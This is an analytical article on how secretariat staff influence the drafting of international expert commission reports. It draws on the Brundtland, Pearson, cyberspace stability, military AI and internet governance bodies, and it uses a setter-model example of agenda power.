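# Who drafts the report: secretariats and staff in international expert commissions

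## Expert commissions, their staff and the power of the first draft

An international expert commission is a temporary body of prominent people, often former ministers, diplomats or scientists, who study a policy problem and publish a report on it under their own names. They serve in a personal capacity and do not speak for the governments or institutions they come from. A secretariat of paid staff supports them. Some of the staff are seconded, meaning on loan from an employer who often keeps paying their salary. The staff organise the meetings and usually write the papers that the members discuss, so members may sign a report that other people largely wrote.

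One example is the World Commission on Environment and Development, known as the Brundtland Commission after its chair, the Norwegian politician Gro Harlem Brundtland. It is known for its definition of sustainable development. *The Brundtland Commission* (2013), an article based on the commission's archives, reports that the members met eight times between October 1984 and February 1987 and worked each time from texts the secretariat supplied. By mid-1986 members from rich and poor countries were close to deadlock over how far technology could overcome physical limits to growth, and how much wealth would have to be redistributed if it could not. Nitin Desai, an Indian economist employed by the commission, then wrote a paper meant to be acceptable to all of them. He called a development path sustainable if it met present needs without "compromising the ability to do the same in future". The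 members adopted the paper as the core of their position, and the published definition follows his sentence closely.

The International Institute for Sustainable Development, whose board Jim MacNeill once chaired, credits the definition to him rather than to Desai in *A Tribute to James 'Jim' W. MacNeill (1928–2016)*. MacNeill headed the commission's secretariat, so on either account the author was a member of staff. The institute's note introducing MacNeill's *Brundtland Revisited* (2013) also calls him the lead author of the whole report. *Framing Sustainable Development*, a paper for the report's twentieth anniversary, calls Desai "a key draftsman". Desai's paper of 27 June 1986 is the better evidence of who wrote the definition itself, although the historian who cites it got it from Desai.

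### Commissions since 1969

*Commission Diplomacy* (Evans 2013), by the former Australian foreign minister Gareth Evans, is the broadest survey of international expert commissions. It starts with the report on development aid that Lester Pearson, a former Canadian prime minister, delivered in 1969. Commissions became more frequent with Willy Brandt's on relations between rich and poor countries (1980), Olof Palme's on disarmament (1982) and Brundtland's (1987). Evans counts more than thirty since then, with over five hundred individual members. He includes only bodies with an international and independent membership, a global problem to address and a limited life, usually two or three years. The Brandt, Palme and Brundtland commissions also set the pattern of having a full-time secretariat with money for research, consultation and publicity.

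Evans says an ideal commission would add knowledge, draw attention to a neglected problem, find a way of discussing it that more people can accept, set an agenda with measurable milestones and directly influence what governments do. Few if any do all of this. The Brundtland commission changed the vocabulary of environmental policy and led to the Rio Earth Summit of 1992, while others "have sunk utterly without trace". He attributes the difference to a clear task, the way the commission works (leadership, membership, staff, consultation, follow-up) and the context, above all timing. He thinks that who sponsors a commission has no real effect on what it writes.

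Evans is an insider who assembled one of these commissions, co-chaired two and sat on three more. Edward Luck, who also served on such bodies, is more critical. According to a review in the magazine Policy Options, he complains that commissions blur inquiry with advocacy, and that their reports suffer when outsiders suspect that somebody "cooked" the result from the outset. Neither man gives the staff more than passing attention. The main scholarly collection, Thakur, Cooper and English's *International commissions and the power of ideas* (2005), is organised mostly by commission, and none of its chapter titles focuses on staff. Much of the detail about drafting has to come from archives and memoirs.

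### Three kinds of body

People use "expert group", "panel" and "commission" almost interchangeably, but the rules differ in ways that matter to whoever holds the pen.

| Body | Who chooses the members | Who must accept the text | May it recommend policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert commission | The sponsor or the chair | The members, who usually seek unanimity but may dissent | Yes |
| Group of governmental experts | States, at the UN Secretary-General's invitation | Normally every member | Yes, where all agree |
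| Scientific assessment panel | Varies with its founding rules | Its members or authors; in some panels governments also approve a summary | Usually not |

A group of governmental experts is more like a negotiation than its name suggests. In one such group, on preventing an arms race in outer space, states nominated the experts and the UN General Assembly told them to operate by consensus, meaning adoption without formal objection, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA). UNODA's list of such groups includes an earlier one on the same subject whose explicit task was to recommend elements for a treaty. Under consensus, an objector can block part of a report without blocking the rest. NTI's *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)* recounts that the groups reviewing the UN register of arms transfers failed to agree on adding new classes of equipment but did agree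 on better reporting forms.

Scientific assessment panels summarise research for governments. The newest prominent case is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose rules are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025). It must give the UN one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year. Global Solutions Initiative's *The UN Reaches AI Consensus* explains that the panel's forty experts serve in a personal capacity for three years and elect their own co-chairs. Drafting is still political under a ban on recommending policy, because someone has to decide which findings go into the summary and how alarming they should sound.

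### Who does what, and when

The *sponsor* is the government, organisation, company or foundation that starts or pays for a commission. The *chair* runs the meetings, settles disputes and answers for the report in public. *Members* discuss, amend and sign the report. The *secretariat* plans the work and often drafts the report, and its head may be called the executive secretary or secretary-general. *Consultants* write particular studies for a fee. A *rapporteur* records the discussion and turns it into text, and may be a member, an official or an outsider.

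One organisation can fill several of these roles at once. The secretariat of the Independent Commission on Multilateralism (ICM) was a think tank, the International Peace Institute. According to the commission's website, the institute "took the lead in drafting the final report". It worked under the secretary-general's direction and in cooperation with the commission's chairs.

Staff can affect a report's content at every stage from mandate to publication. Most of the examples below come from the Pearson Commission, whose papers the historian Matthew Wright examined for *The Pearson Commission, Aid Diplomacy and the Rise of the World Bank* (2017).

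1. **Mandate.** The sponsor normally sets the terms of reference, but officials and advisers write them. George Woods, president of the World Bank, proposed the Pearson inquiry in a speech that two journalists turned aid specialists, William Clark and Barbara Ward, helped him compose.
2. **Members.** Edward Hamilton, the staff director, dictated the first outline of Pearson's letter to the German chancellor about who the German member should be.
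3. **Outline.** MacNeill proposed that the Brundtland Commission study the causes of environmental damage rather than its symptoms, and the members readily agreed. That decided a good deal about the chapters.
4. **Evidence.** Staff choose which studies to commission and which witnesses to hear.
5. **Meetings.** Staff propose the agenda, the papers and even the city. Hamilton wanted a session in the Netherlands to win over the Dutch; the members preferred Copenhagen.
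6. **First draft.** Whoever writes it picks the headings, the order and the default wording of each claim.
7. **Revision.** Someone has to decide what a meeting concluded and put it into sentences. Desai's paper belongs here.
8. **Adoption.** Staff often suggest the compromise wording when members are stuck.
9. **Publication.** Editing, the executive summary and the press material come last. Busy readers may see nothing else, and members are likely to have the least time for them.

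### Why members delegate

Commission members hand work to staff because they lack time and, often, specialist knowledge. The World Bank's *Activities of the Commission on International Development* (1969), a progress report on Pearson's inquiry, acknowledges both reasons. Only Pearson worked full time. The other seven members were "intensely busy" and were due to meet four times, for periods ranging from two days near Montreal to a full week in Geneva. Sixteen senior professionals did most of the research and analysis, each in charge of a large subject such as trade, the volume of aid or the debt problem. Each paper began as one person's work, and the whole staff debated it before it went to the members.

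The imbalance was deliberate. When a Canadian scientist complained that the commission had no scientists, Pearson answered that he had picked men with political experience who could persuade legislatures, not specialists. Edward Boyle, the British member, assured his party leader that the job would take him abroad for no more than a fortnight. In Wright's reading, the members mainly told the secretariat what was politically acceptable and later helped promote the report. The main drafting took place in the secretariat's Washington offices, with Pearson closely involved from Ottawa.

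Political scientists call this a problem of delegation. A principal (here the members) relies on an agent (the staff) who knows more about the subject and may want something different. The difference can be innocent, since a specialist who has spent ten years on debt relief will tend to think it deserves a chapter. The staff also differ among themselves. Wright found Pearson's secretariat more varied in origin and politics than the members, and its disputes showed in the writing.

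Members who know and care about a subject can regain control of the text from the staff. In June 1985 the Brundtland secretariat circulated a draft that treated the world economy as an appendage of the biosphere, one that spread environmental damage around the globe. Shridath Ramphal, a member and then Secretary-General of the Commonwealth, attacked it for leaving out politics. He argued that poor countries degraded their own soil because poverty and an unequal world gave them little choice. That autumn's revised draft put poverty at the centre and said that the wealthy few largely steered world development. As Evans puts it, even the finest staff cannot do a commission's job if its leading members have no strong and shared view of what they want. Where no member has a view, the staff's draft will probably stand.

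### The setter model

Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) uses a simple model of local budgets to show how much power the right to write the proposal can give. A school superintendent proposes a sum, and the voters accept or reject it. If they reject it, a fallback sum applies. Voters cannot hold out for the budget they like best, because nobody will put it to them. Romer and Rosenthal call the person with the sole right to propose the *agenda setter*.

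Suppose a commission is choosing how strongly its report should warn of some danger, from 0 (no warning) to 10 (the gravest possible). Its five members prefer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, so the median member prefers 5. The drafter prefers 9. If the members reject the draft, an older text at 2 stands. Everyone cares only about how close the text is to their own ideal.

Suppose first that members can only accept or reject the draft, by majority vote. The median member, at 5, is 3 points from the fallback at 2, so she will accept a text up to 3 points away on the other side, which puts the limit at 2×5−2 = 8. She is indifferent between 8 and the fallback, and in the model she then votes yes. The members at 6 and 7 prefer 8 to 2, so the drafter has a majority for a text stronger than any member wanted.

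If every member must agree, the most reluctant one sets the limit. She prefers 3, so the drafter can get at most 2×3−2 = 4. It still matters who writes the draft, because she would have proposed 3 herself, and all the others would have accepted it over 2.

If instead any member may propose an amendment and a majority decides, the text moves to 5 and the drafter's advantage disappears. The members at 3, 4 and 5 would vote for 5 over anything higher, and the members at 5, 6 and 7 would vote for it over anything lower.

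The fallback matters as much as the voting rule. If members accept or reject the draft by majority vote, a fallback of 4 would limit the drafter to 6. A fallback of 0 would let her have her full 9, since the median member would then accept anything up to 10. Romer and Rosenthal show that, in general, the worse the fallback, the more the setter can extract. They also show that most voters may be better off when the setter can raise some tax without asking them, because this removes the threat of having no service at all. They proposed testing the idea in Oregon, where the fallback for a school budget depended on what the district had spent in 1916. Many commissions have no older text to return to. If talks fail, there is no report, and members whose names have been attached to it for two years may concede a lot to avoid that.

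The arithmetic rests on strong assumptions. There is one vote on one issue, the setter knows exactly what each voter wants, voters act independently, and nobody bargains across issues or forms a coalition. The formula also treats a text that is 3 points too strong as exactly as bad as one that is 3 points too weak, which the original model does not require. Rosenthal (2012) concedes in *The Setter Model* that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure" on politics. He writes that one must specify what setters and voters want, the rules, what each side knows and whether voters look ahead before the model predicts anything. A commission breaks most of the arithmetic's assumptions. It meets several times, trades one paragraph for another, and may have a chair who rewrites the draft before any member sees it. The drafter may also be a cautious official who wants a weaker warning rather than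 a stronger one.

Most commissions let members amend the draft, so in theory the text should end up at 5. But to amend it, a member has to find the passage, write something better, check it against the other chapters and persuade colleagues who are tired of the subject. Suppose the median member would rather accept a text 1 point from her ideal than do all that, and the others feel the same about the effort. A draft at 6 then survives, even though a majority would have preferred 5 if someone else had written it. When the deadline is too close for anyone to redraft, members can again only accept or reject the text, whatever the formal rule.

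A commission's schedule affects the balance of power between its members and its staff. The Brundtland Commission's members argued over successive drafts from June 1985 to September 1986, and the emphasis shifted from the world economy to poverty, then to affluence and back towards poverty. The Pearson Commission's members held their last meeting in August 1969, and their report was due at the end of September.

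## Choosing, housing and paying the secretariat

A commission needs staff, office space and money for salaries before it can set a schedule. A sponsor has roughly four options. It can use its own ministry's officials, or second people to a UN office, the model for the Swiss-supported secretariat of a working group on internet governance in 2004. It can also ask a think tank to do the job, or let the commission set up its own office, as the Brundtland Commission did.

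| Arrangement | Expertise | Speed | Access | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry officials | Good on diplomacy, thinner on research | Fast, since they are already on the payroll | Direct to one government and its embassies | Weak: they go back to working for the minister |
| Secondees in a UN office | Good on procedure | Slow if governments must first release people and money | To all member states | Formally neutral, though each secondee has another employer |
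| Think tank | Specialists and a network of outside researchers | Fast, with staff and contacts in place | As good as the host's contacts | The host has views of its own and may need the sponsor's next grant |
| New office | Recruited for the task | Slow to start | Built from nothing, mostly through the chair | Strong from day to day, but the money still comes from sponsors |

These are tendencies, and a good head of secretariat can overcome most of them. Time may be a smaller obstacle than it looks. Evans reckons that setting up a commission can take up to three months, after which two years is more than enough to research, write and promote a report. Reputation is harder to acquire. Evans cites Jon Pedersen's point that a think tank builds its reputation over many publications, while a commission has only one chance. A host lends the commission its name and remains after the commission's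 work ends.

### The cyber commission

The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, has run the secretariats of two commissions. The earlier one, the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, worked from 2017 to 2019 on voluntary norms of behaviour for states and companies online, and had 28 commissioners from 16 countries. Its last co-chairs were Michael Chertoff, a former US Secretary of Homeland Security, and Latha Reddy, a former deputy national security adviser of India. Marina Kaljurand, a former foreign minister of Estonia, chaired it before them.

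The secretariat of the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace was at work before the commission existed, according to an appendix to the commission's final report, *Advancing Cyberstability* (2019). In 2015 HCSS organised a session on peace and security to prepare for an international cyberspace conference in The Hague. The session stressed the need for a format that included companies and civil society, and the conference declaration drew heavily on it. HCSS then gathered the first backers (Microsoft, the Internet Society and the Dutch foreign ministry), wrote a strategic plan and brought in a second think tank, the EastWest Institute. In August 2016 HCSS convened a meeting at Harvard that drafted the mission statement and the main requirements for the commission's structure and membership. The commission opened at the Munich Security Conference six months later, with the Dutch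 foreign minister, Bert Koenders, as its patron.

Here the staff, who are the agent in the delegation problem, came before their principals and helped decide what sort of principals they would have. The co-chairs acknowledge this in their opening letter, where they call the secretariat "instrumental in the Commission's creation".

Alexander Klimburg of HCSS directed the secretariat, with Bruce McConnell of the EastWest Institute as co-director and a project manager at each institute. According to the HCSS project page, *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, their job was "operational support", and the work continued until December 2021, two years after the report, when the last of a series of follow-up papers appeared.

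The commission had a research advisory group of more than 200 experts on an email list. Sean Kanuck chaired it, with deputies for law, internet governance, peace and security, and technical security. The commission paid for over twenty studies and heard most of their authors in person. Kanuck attended every commission meeting and reported to both the secretariat and the commissioners, so the staff played a part in how evidence reached the commissioners.

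An organisation chart in ICANN GAC's *Meeting with the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace (GCSC)* also shows a management board and a government advisory board. (ICANN coordinates the internet's names and addresses, and the GAC is its committee of governments.) Unfortunately, the commission's published history does not explain what either board did. Governments partly paid for the commission, and a board that let them advise it is an obvious way for them to influence its work.

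An early profile, dig.watch's *Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, lists the Netherlands, Singapore and Microsoft as the main partners, with the Internet Society and Estonia one tier below. By the end, France, the Internet Society and Afilias, a company that ran internet domains, had joined the top tier. Switzerland, Estonia and Japan's communications ministry were in the second tier, and Google, the African Union Commission and the hacker conference Black Hat were in the third. The lists rank the funders but give no amounts. Some of the backers had other ties to the commission. It met at Black Hat in Las Vegas, at Singapore's cyber week and at the UN's disarmament research institute in Geneva. One commissioner, the internet engineer Olaf Kolkman, was on the Internet Society's staff.

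### Where the "public core" came from

The commission agreed on its first norm at a meeting in Delhi in November 2017. Under the norm, neither governments nor anyone else should deliberately do serious harm to the working or integrity of the internet's "public core". Kolkman (2017), in *Reflections from the Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace*, admitted that many readers would find "public core" undefined. He wrote that the commissioners understood it to include routing, the domain name system, security certificates and communications cables, and that they would refine it later. They had therefore agreed on the phrase before settling what it covered, which suggests that it came to them already written.

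The phrase "public core" came from the Netherlands. In 2015 the Netherlands Scientific Council for Government Policy, an independent adviser to the Dutch government, published *The Public Core of the Internet*, by Dennis Broeders. It proposed that states treat the internet's main protocols and infrastructure as a global public good and agree on a norm against interfering with them. The commission's first set of research papers, dated the same month as the Delhi meeting, included one by Joanna Kulesza and Rolf Weber on protecting the public core. The final report does not mention the Dutch council in its explanation of the norm or in its history of the commission.

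An idea from the Dutch government's advisers became the first product of a commission with a Dutch patron, Dutch money and an office in The Hague. This may reflect the sponsor's influence, but a secretariat in The Hague would have known the council's report even if the ministry never mentioned it. Three of the commissioners were also Dutch (Kolkman, Marietje Schaake and Uri Rosenthal, a former foreign minister), and any of them could have suggested the phrase. The finished text doesn't show whether it came from the ministry, the staff or the members, but the commissioning brief for the research papers and the drafts from before Delhi would help to settle the question.

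To define the public core, a working group of the commission surveyed experts on communications infrastructure and cyber defence, asking which parts of the infrastructure most deserved protection. A 2019 briefing for ICANN's Governmental Advisory Committee lists four components: packet routing, naming and numbering systems, the cryptography behind security and identity, and physical transmission media. The final report, later that year, adds software and data centres.

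Microsoft sells both of these, and Afilias ran domain registries, which are part of the naming systems. These connections may mean little, because anyone who wanted to keep the internet working would list its registries. According to the report, experts also thought far more categories deserved protection. The report does not record who asked for the two additions.

### Two other think-tank secretariats

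The cyber commission aimed to continue the work of the Global Commission on Internet Governance (2014–2016), which also had two host think tanks, the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI) in Canada and Chatham House in London. Carl Bildt, a former prime minister of Sweden, chaired the earlier commission. Its report, *One Internet*, called for a "social compact" in which governments, companies, civil society and engineers would restore trust in the internet.

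The two commissions had completely different hosts but involved some of the same people. Chertoff, Reddy and the political scientist Joseph Nye sat on both. Bildt became a special representative of the later one, a post that, according to dig.watch, existed to link it with earlier initiatives. Both commissions wanted companies and engineers to be involved alongside governments, and the members could easily have brought this idea from one to the other. A resemblance between two reports is therefore weak evidence of staff influence, even when the same staff worked on both.

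On paper, the International Peace Institute had a larger role in the Independent Commission on Multilateralism (ICM). It was to take the lead in drafting the final report and publish fifteen reports on separate issues. The advisers listed on the ICM's website include the Red Cross's former lead counsel on its legal status and immunities, Guatemala's former lead negotiator on the sustainable development goals, and a former foreign editor of the *New York Times*. A host that offers a team like that can do the legal, diplomatic and writing work without much help from the commission's members. The chair and co-chairs supervised the team, and boards of ministers and of ambassadors in New York, Vienna and Geneva gave feedback.

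That account comes from the commission's own website, which the secretariat may well have written. It is still more candid than "operational support". The two phrases may differ because the work differed, or only because the hosts were not equally willing to take credit.

### HCSS and the military AI commission

HCSS's second commission was the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched it at a summit on military AI in The Hague in 2023, and the foreign ministry asked HCSS to act as the commission's secretariat. Byung-se Yun, a former foreign minister of South Korea, chaired it. Most of the seventeen commissioners were academics, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and a group of 31 experts advised them. Several members took part in the drafting, whereas Pearson's fellow commissioners had been too busy to do much of it.

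The result, GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), is unusually open about who did what. It names Sofia Romansky of HCSS as "penholder and project coordinator" ("penholder" is the diplomats' term for the person in charge of a draft). Michel Rademaker headed the secretariat and Tim Sweijs was its scientific adviser. Five commissioners formed a drafting committee: Jeroen van den Hoven, Michael Horowitz, Denise Garcia, Jimena Sofia Viveros Alvarez and Thompson Chengeta. They and the members who led the commission's separate strands of work "played a central role in shaping the report's structure and content". Three of the outside experts reviewed the text throughout. The chair and commissioners are solely responsible for the report's views.

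The writing took most of 2025. Outsiders criticised the work in a "red teaming exercise" in February and March. In May commissioners and experts worked on the draft in Abu Dhabi, according to HCSS. The last meeting was on 24 and 25 June, and HCSS reported that the secretariat was finalising the report as the commission gathered. A "silent procedure" followed in July and August, which in diplomatic practice means that a text stands unless someone objects before a deadline. After June, anyone who disliked a passage had to object to a nearly finished text, with no further meeting at which to win allies. This favours the existing text, as in the setter model, although five members had helped to produce it.

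The report's acknowledgements list the people and organisations that commented in the two rounds, including the Red Cross, several independent researchers, and the foreign or defence ministries of the Netherlands, Britain, Spain, South Korea, Kenya and Singapore. The sponsor therefore had a chance to comment before publication. The acknowledgements do not record what the Dutch ministries asked for or whether they got it.

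The staff's part is clearer in a shorter text, GC REAIM's *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the UN Secretary-General. According to a footnote, Chengeta, a commission member, wrote the first draft, and the secretariat, along with several commissioners and experts, contributed "edits, drafting specific language and ideas". So the staff supplied some of the content as well as edits.

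Library records are a poor guide to who drafted a report. In the University of Notre Dame's entry for GC REAIM's main report, the recommended citation names the commission and one commissioner, Mary Ellen O'Connell. She is a professor at Notre Dame and was not on the drafting committee.

None of the three people on HCSS's second secretariat appears in the staff list of its first, which served the cyber commission. Hardly any members carried over either. HCSS's *GC REAIM World Map* lists Schaake among the commissioners, but she is missing from the list in the final report.

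The working methods are much more alike. Both commissions had a large outside expert group, a series of papers by researchers, meetings timed to coincide with bigger conferences, and a round of comments on draft text. Their mission statements are nearly identical, and the military AI commission's was evidently adapted from the cyber commission's. HCSS wrote that the cyber commission would "promote mutual awareness and understanding" among communities and contribute to "an essential global task", namely coherence in policy and norms. Its page on the military AI commission uses the same two phrases in the same order, with "AI in the military domain" in place of cybersecurity.

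Beyond the mission statement, the two commissions' work is less similar. The cyber commission began with specific norms, published them in batches, and only then worked out a definition of stability and a set of principles. The military report has three guiding principles, five core recommendations and advice for each stage in the life of an AI system. Its main idea is "responsibility by design", which means building legal and ethical requirements into a system from the earliest stage of development. This idea does not obviously derive from any of the eight cyber norms. HCSS is not alone in applying cyber experience to military AI. *From Cyberspace to AI* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, also looks for lessons in cyber.

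### Does it matter who pays?

Evans has worked under every kind of sponsor: single governments, groups of governments, the UN and private foundations. He says commissions take their independence very seriously and behave in much the same way whoever set them up. In his view, a report's success depends on "the merits of the tune produced, not who is paying the piper". He grants that, apart from the UN, the sponsors have consistently been Northern, which has drawn criticism and led to a counterpart from developing countries, the South Commission of 1990.

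Evans is writing as an insider, and another part of his chapter weakens his testimony. He calls the terms of reference crucially important and says that the sponsor usually defines them. A ministry that has chosen the question, and perhaps the secretariat too, has shaped the report a good deal even if it never edits the text. Evans can reasonably claim only that sponsors do not dictate the conclusions once the work has begun.

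The cyber commission is the better test of that narrower claim because its funders had so much at stake. It openly drew on some of their ideas. In its briefing for ICANN GAC, the commission said that norms developed by Microsoft and the Internet Society had inspired its own, along with the reports of the UN's cyber groups. The final norms also leave governments considerable room to act. States that support the public core norm may still carry out operations that have no substantial effect on the general population, and the norm against tampering with products does not forbid targeted interception for military espionage or criminal investigations.

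Other parts of the text suit the funders less well. Under its norms, states should normally disclose the software flaws they discover, which their intelligence agencies may prefer to keep for use. Under the same norms, producers should take reasonable steps against serious vulnerabilities, and companies should not hack back at their attackers. Besides, a commission led by a former head of Homeland Security might well have protected espionage without any prompting from a funder. The funders' ideas reached the text, but the published record does not show that their funding was the reason.

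Critics of Northern commissions argue that nobody has to interfere with the drafting if the people involved already see the problem as the sponsor does, and Evans's argument does not fully answer them. Of the 28 cyber commissioners, nine were American and three Dutch, while two came from Africa and one from Latin America. Evans himself agrees that many commissions have been too like-minded, and says that none would now be credible with a mainly Western membership. Some sceptics also see consultation with campaign groups as a way for a Northern government's commission to gain legitimacy from them. He replies that such groups are now too important to policy to ignore. That may be true, but the sponsor and its secretariat are still free to decide whom to consult and what to do with the replies.

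Company money raises a related worry. SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026) discusses the danger that industry will gain too much influence over international rules on military AI. GC REAIM seems to have been less exposed to this than the cyber commission. The organisations its report credits with involvement or support are think tanks, university bodies and the British foreign ministry, with no technology company among them. But armed forces buy and use these systems, so any rules would also bind defence ministries, and several of them commented on the text.

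Britain's foreign ministry paid for the experts' nineteen policy notes and also sent in comments. HCSS's *GC REAIM Publications* says that the experts had full discretion over their topics. This sensible safeguard somewhat separates the funder from the evidence, but not from the draft.

Evans also applies his claim to how the world receives a report, but these cases count against him. France, one of the cyber commission's main funders, launched the Paris Call for Trust and Security in Cyberspace in 2018, and the Call refers to five of the commission's eight norms. The Netherlands joined GC REAIM and HCSS in presenting the military AI report at a UN event in October 2025, according to UNODA's *Responsible by Design* (2025). The document of the next military AI summit, on the Spanish foreign ministry's website, takes note of the report, which is about the weakest form of diplomatic recognition.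 Spain's foreign and defence ministries had commented on the report before publication.

A sponsor can also abandon its commission. Evans says a change of government in Australia led to the "effective disowning" of the Canberra Commission's 1996 report on eliminating nuclear weapons, which the previous government had sponsored. He credits one member, the American general Lee Butler, with doing more than anyone to keep its findings alive.

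## From outline to final text: the Working Group on Internet Governance

Few bodies have documented their own drafting as thoroughly as the UN's Working Group on Internet Governance. It had forty members, met four times in and around Geneva between November 2004 and June 2005, and produced a report of about twenty pages. The UN Secretary-General appointed the members, half of them from governments and half from companies, campaign groups, universities and the organisations that run the internet. All served in a personal capacity, as on an expert commission, but many were serving officials, as in a group of governmental experts. (The Global Commission on Internet Governance, which came ten years later, was a separate body.)

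Four of the people involved have described the work. The chair, Nitin Desai, was the economist who had written the Brundtland Commission's compromise paper. He, group member Don MacLean and staff member Frank March each wrote a chapter of *Reforming Internet Governance*, a book that the United Nations ICT Task Force (2005) published within months of the report. Markus Kummer, the Swiss diplomat who headed the secretariat, gave the fullest account in a tenth-anniversary collection, *The Working Group on Internet Governance* (Drake 2016). His description of the four meetings repeats many of MacLean's sentences word for word, so the two accounts are not independent on those points. All four men were proud of the result, which may have influenced their descriptions of how well everyone got along.

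### Before the first meeting

The group came out of a dispute at the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The dispute was mainly about the role of the United States. ICANN managed names and addresses under an agreement with the US Department of Commerce, which also had to approve every change to the root zone file, the master list that tells computers where to find .com, .uk and all the other top-level domains. Some governments wanted to give the UN a say, and others were content with the existing arrangement. Switzerland mediated, and Kummer led the talks on this subject.

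The Swiss draft proposed a working group and, as Kummer recalls, suggested some of its tasks, including a working definition of internet governance and a list of the policy issues involved. Both are in the mandate that the summit adopted. Three months later the UN put Kummer, who had helped to write the mandate, in charge of the secretariat.

At a workshop in February 2004, while the UN was still sounding him out, he suggested that the group start from the broadest possible definition, to avoid "an undue focus on any single organization", by which he meant ICANN. He repeated the advice at one conference after another. By September, when more than 250 people attended an open consultation in Geneva, the idea had general support, although many of them also wanted the group to concentrate on a few priorities. A broad scope suited ICANN, because a group that also had to discuss spam and cybercrime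 would have less time to discuss ICANN's faults. It also let developing countries raise complaints of their own, such as the cost of connecting to the rest of the internet.

The UN had no budget for this work. Kummer sought two million dollars, enough for up to six professional staff, and raised just over one million. The money came from Switzerland, the Netherlands, France, ICANN, the regional registries that hand out internet addresses, the Swiss domain registry and a foundation. ICANN was thus helping to fund an inquiry largely about itself. Kummer had argued for a broad scope before he began raising money, so the donation cannot be the reason for it. ICANN's main rival in the debate, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, contributed too, by lending the secretariat a part-time official, according to the staff list in the Working Group on Internet Governance's final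 report (2005).

The secretariat could not afford researchers, so members had to write the papers themselves. Kummer came to think that this may have been "a blessing in disguise", because outsiders could see that the work was the members' own.

Kummer wanted fifteen to twenty members, experts "willing to roll up their sleeves" rather than eminent persons. Achim Steiner, who had run the secretariat of the World Commission on Dams, advised him to consult so widely that the final list would surprise nobody. The consultations doubled the size of the group to forty, because each of the UN's five regional groups insisted on at least four government members and the other sectors needed twenty more to match them. Brazil thought a balanced group would have equal numbers for and against ICANN. South Africa did not accept that employees of multinational companies could speak for developing countries.

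The staff put all the nominations in a table and proposed a selection. Most of the business members came from an International Chamber of Commerce list, and the civil society members came mainly from a list that campaign groups had negotiated among themselves. Kummer sent the proposed selection to New York in early October, and his superiors approved it. As with the cyber commission, the staff helped choose the people they would work for, but here governments and lobbies had put forward most of the names.

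### From 24 issues to 21 papers

Before the first meeting, the secretariat outlined the final report and sent members a questionnaire about issues and priorities. The replies yielded 24 issues. The staff also proposed sorting them by network layer (infrastructure, transport, applications and content), using a simplified version of a standard engineering model.

The members rejected the layers and, MacLean reports, sorted the issues by the goals in the summit's Geneva declaration: fair distribution of resources, access for all, stable and secure functioning, and multilingualism, with a further heading for everything else. Some issues appeared under two headings, but governments had already signed the declaration, so nobody could object to its categories. The categories also changed the questions members would ask. The layers show where in a network a problem arises, whereas it is hard to discuss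 the fair distribution of resources without asking who has too little.

Some members wanted to define internet governance first, and others wanted to begin with principles, but the group accepted the secretariat's proposal to begin with the issues. Yoshio Utsumi, the head of the ITU, urged the meeting to concentrate on ICANN's management of top-level domains. Kummer, who does not name Utsumi, writes that this had little effect.

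By the end of the first meeting the members had an inventory of 46 items. Many overlapped, and MacLean puts the number of separate issues at around thirty. The secretariat then asked who would write about what, and in early February 2005 the group began to publish 21 draft papers on its website.

MacLean gives three reasons why some issues had dropped out along the way. The group merged closely related topics, nobody was willing or able to write a paper on some subjects, and on others the members could not agree enough to publish one. The merging did little harm, but the lack of volunteers is more worrying. The group had no researchers, so an issue could drop out without any opposition if no member had both the expertise and some free time over Christmas to write about it.

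Each paper carried a notice that it was preliminary and did not contain agreed language. Outsiders still criticised the first batch. March recalls complaints about the quality of some papers and about "reinventing the wheel" when experts had already written at length on most of the subjects. He answers that the papers were for the members, who needed a common view of the problems. Desai found that getting people to agree on how things worked was "often enough to resolve differences" about how they should work. When the members went through every step in changing the root zone file, they found that they disagreed only about the authorisation step.

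### How the staff steered

At its second meeting, in February, the group re-sorted its issues into four clusters: infrastructure and core resources such as domain names; the use of the internet, including spam and cybercrime; wider matters that other organisations already handled, such as trade and intellectual property; and development. The passage on these clusters in the group's preliminary report (2005) reappears almost unchanged in the final report four months later.

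After this meeting the secretariat took more control of the work. It divided the first cluster in two, which made five subjects, and proposed that two members from different regions and sectors lead the work on each. It asked for short papers that identified the strengths and weaknesses of existing arrangements. It also wrote a framing paper on the responsibilities of governments, companies and civil society, to precede the others and give their authors a common way of judging existing bodies. The members accepted these methods, and discussed and refined the framing paper before it went online in April. This second round produced sixteen papers, a few days late, and outsiders liked them much better than the first round's.

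The members took the main decisions at their third meeting, in April. They revised the outline to follow their mandate more closely. They decided that the definition should describe internet governance as it was rather than as it ought to be, and chose a few members to draft it. They left the secretariat to write an introduction and merge the existing papers into chapters.

The staff then sent round a questionnaire about what needed to change. It had four parts: a forum for discussion, oversight, coordination between international bodies, and coordination within countries. The final report's proposals for new mechanisms have nearly the same four headings, in the same order. This is the clearest mark the staff left on the structure of the text. By MacLean's account, members had already discussed all four topics at the April meeting, but the staff organized that loose discussion under separate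 headings.

### Seventy-two hours at Bossey

The last meeting opened with a day of public consultation on 14 June 2005. That evening the members moved to the Château de Bossey, a World Council of Churches retreat outside Geneva, where they had seventy-two hours to finish the report.

The secretariat had prepared a 65-page text from the members' papers. March explains that the group had expected to publish a report of about that length and to spend the meeting mostly on an executive summary. Instead, the members wrote a new, short report for ministers and senior officials, and the long text became a background report that they did not formally agree on. MacLean says the members decided this in their opening session. March places the decision on the eve of the meeting and does not say who made it. If March is right, the chair or the staff may have made it before the meeting began.

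Whoever made the decision, it weakened the staff's control over the text. Instead of spending three days amending a long draft, the members now had to write most of the report themselves. Before splitting up, however, the whole group approved the introduction and the definition chapter of the staff's long draft, and asked the secretariat and a few members to cut both down for the short report.

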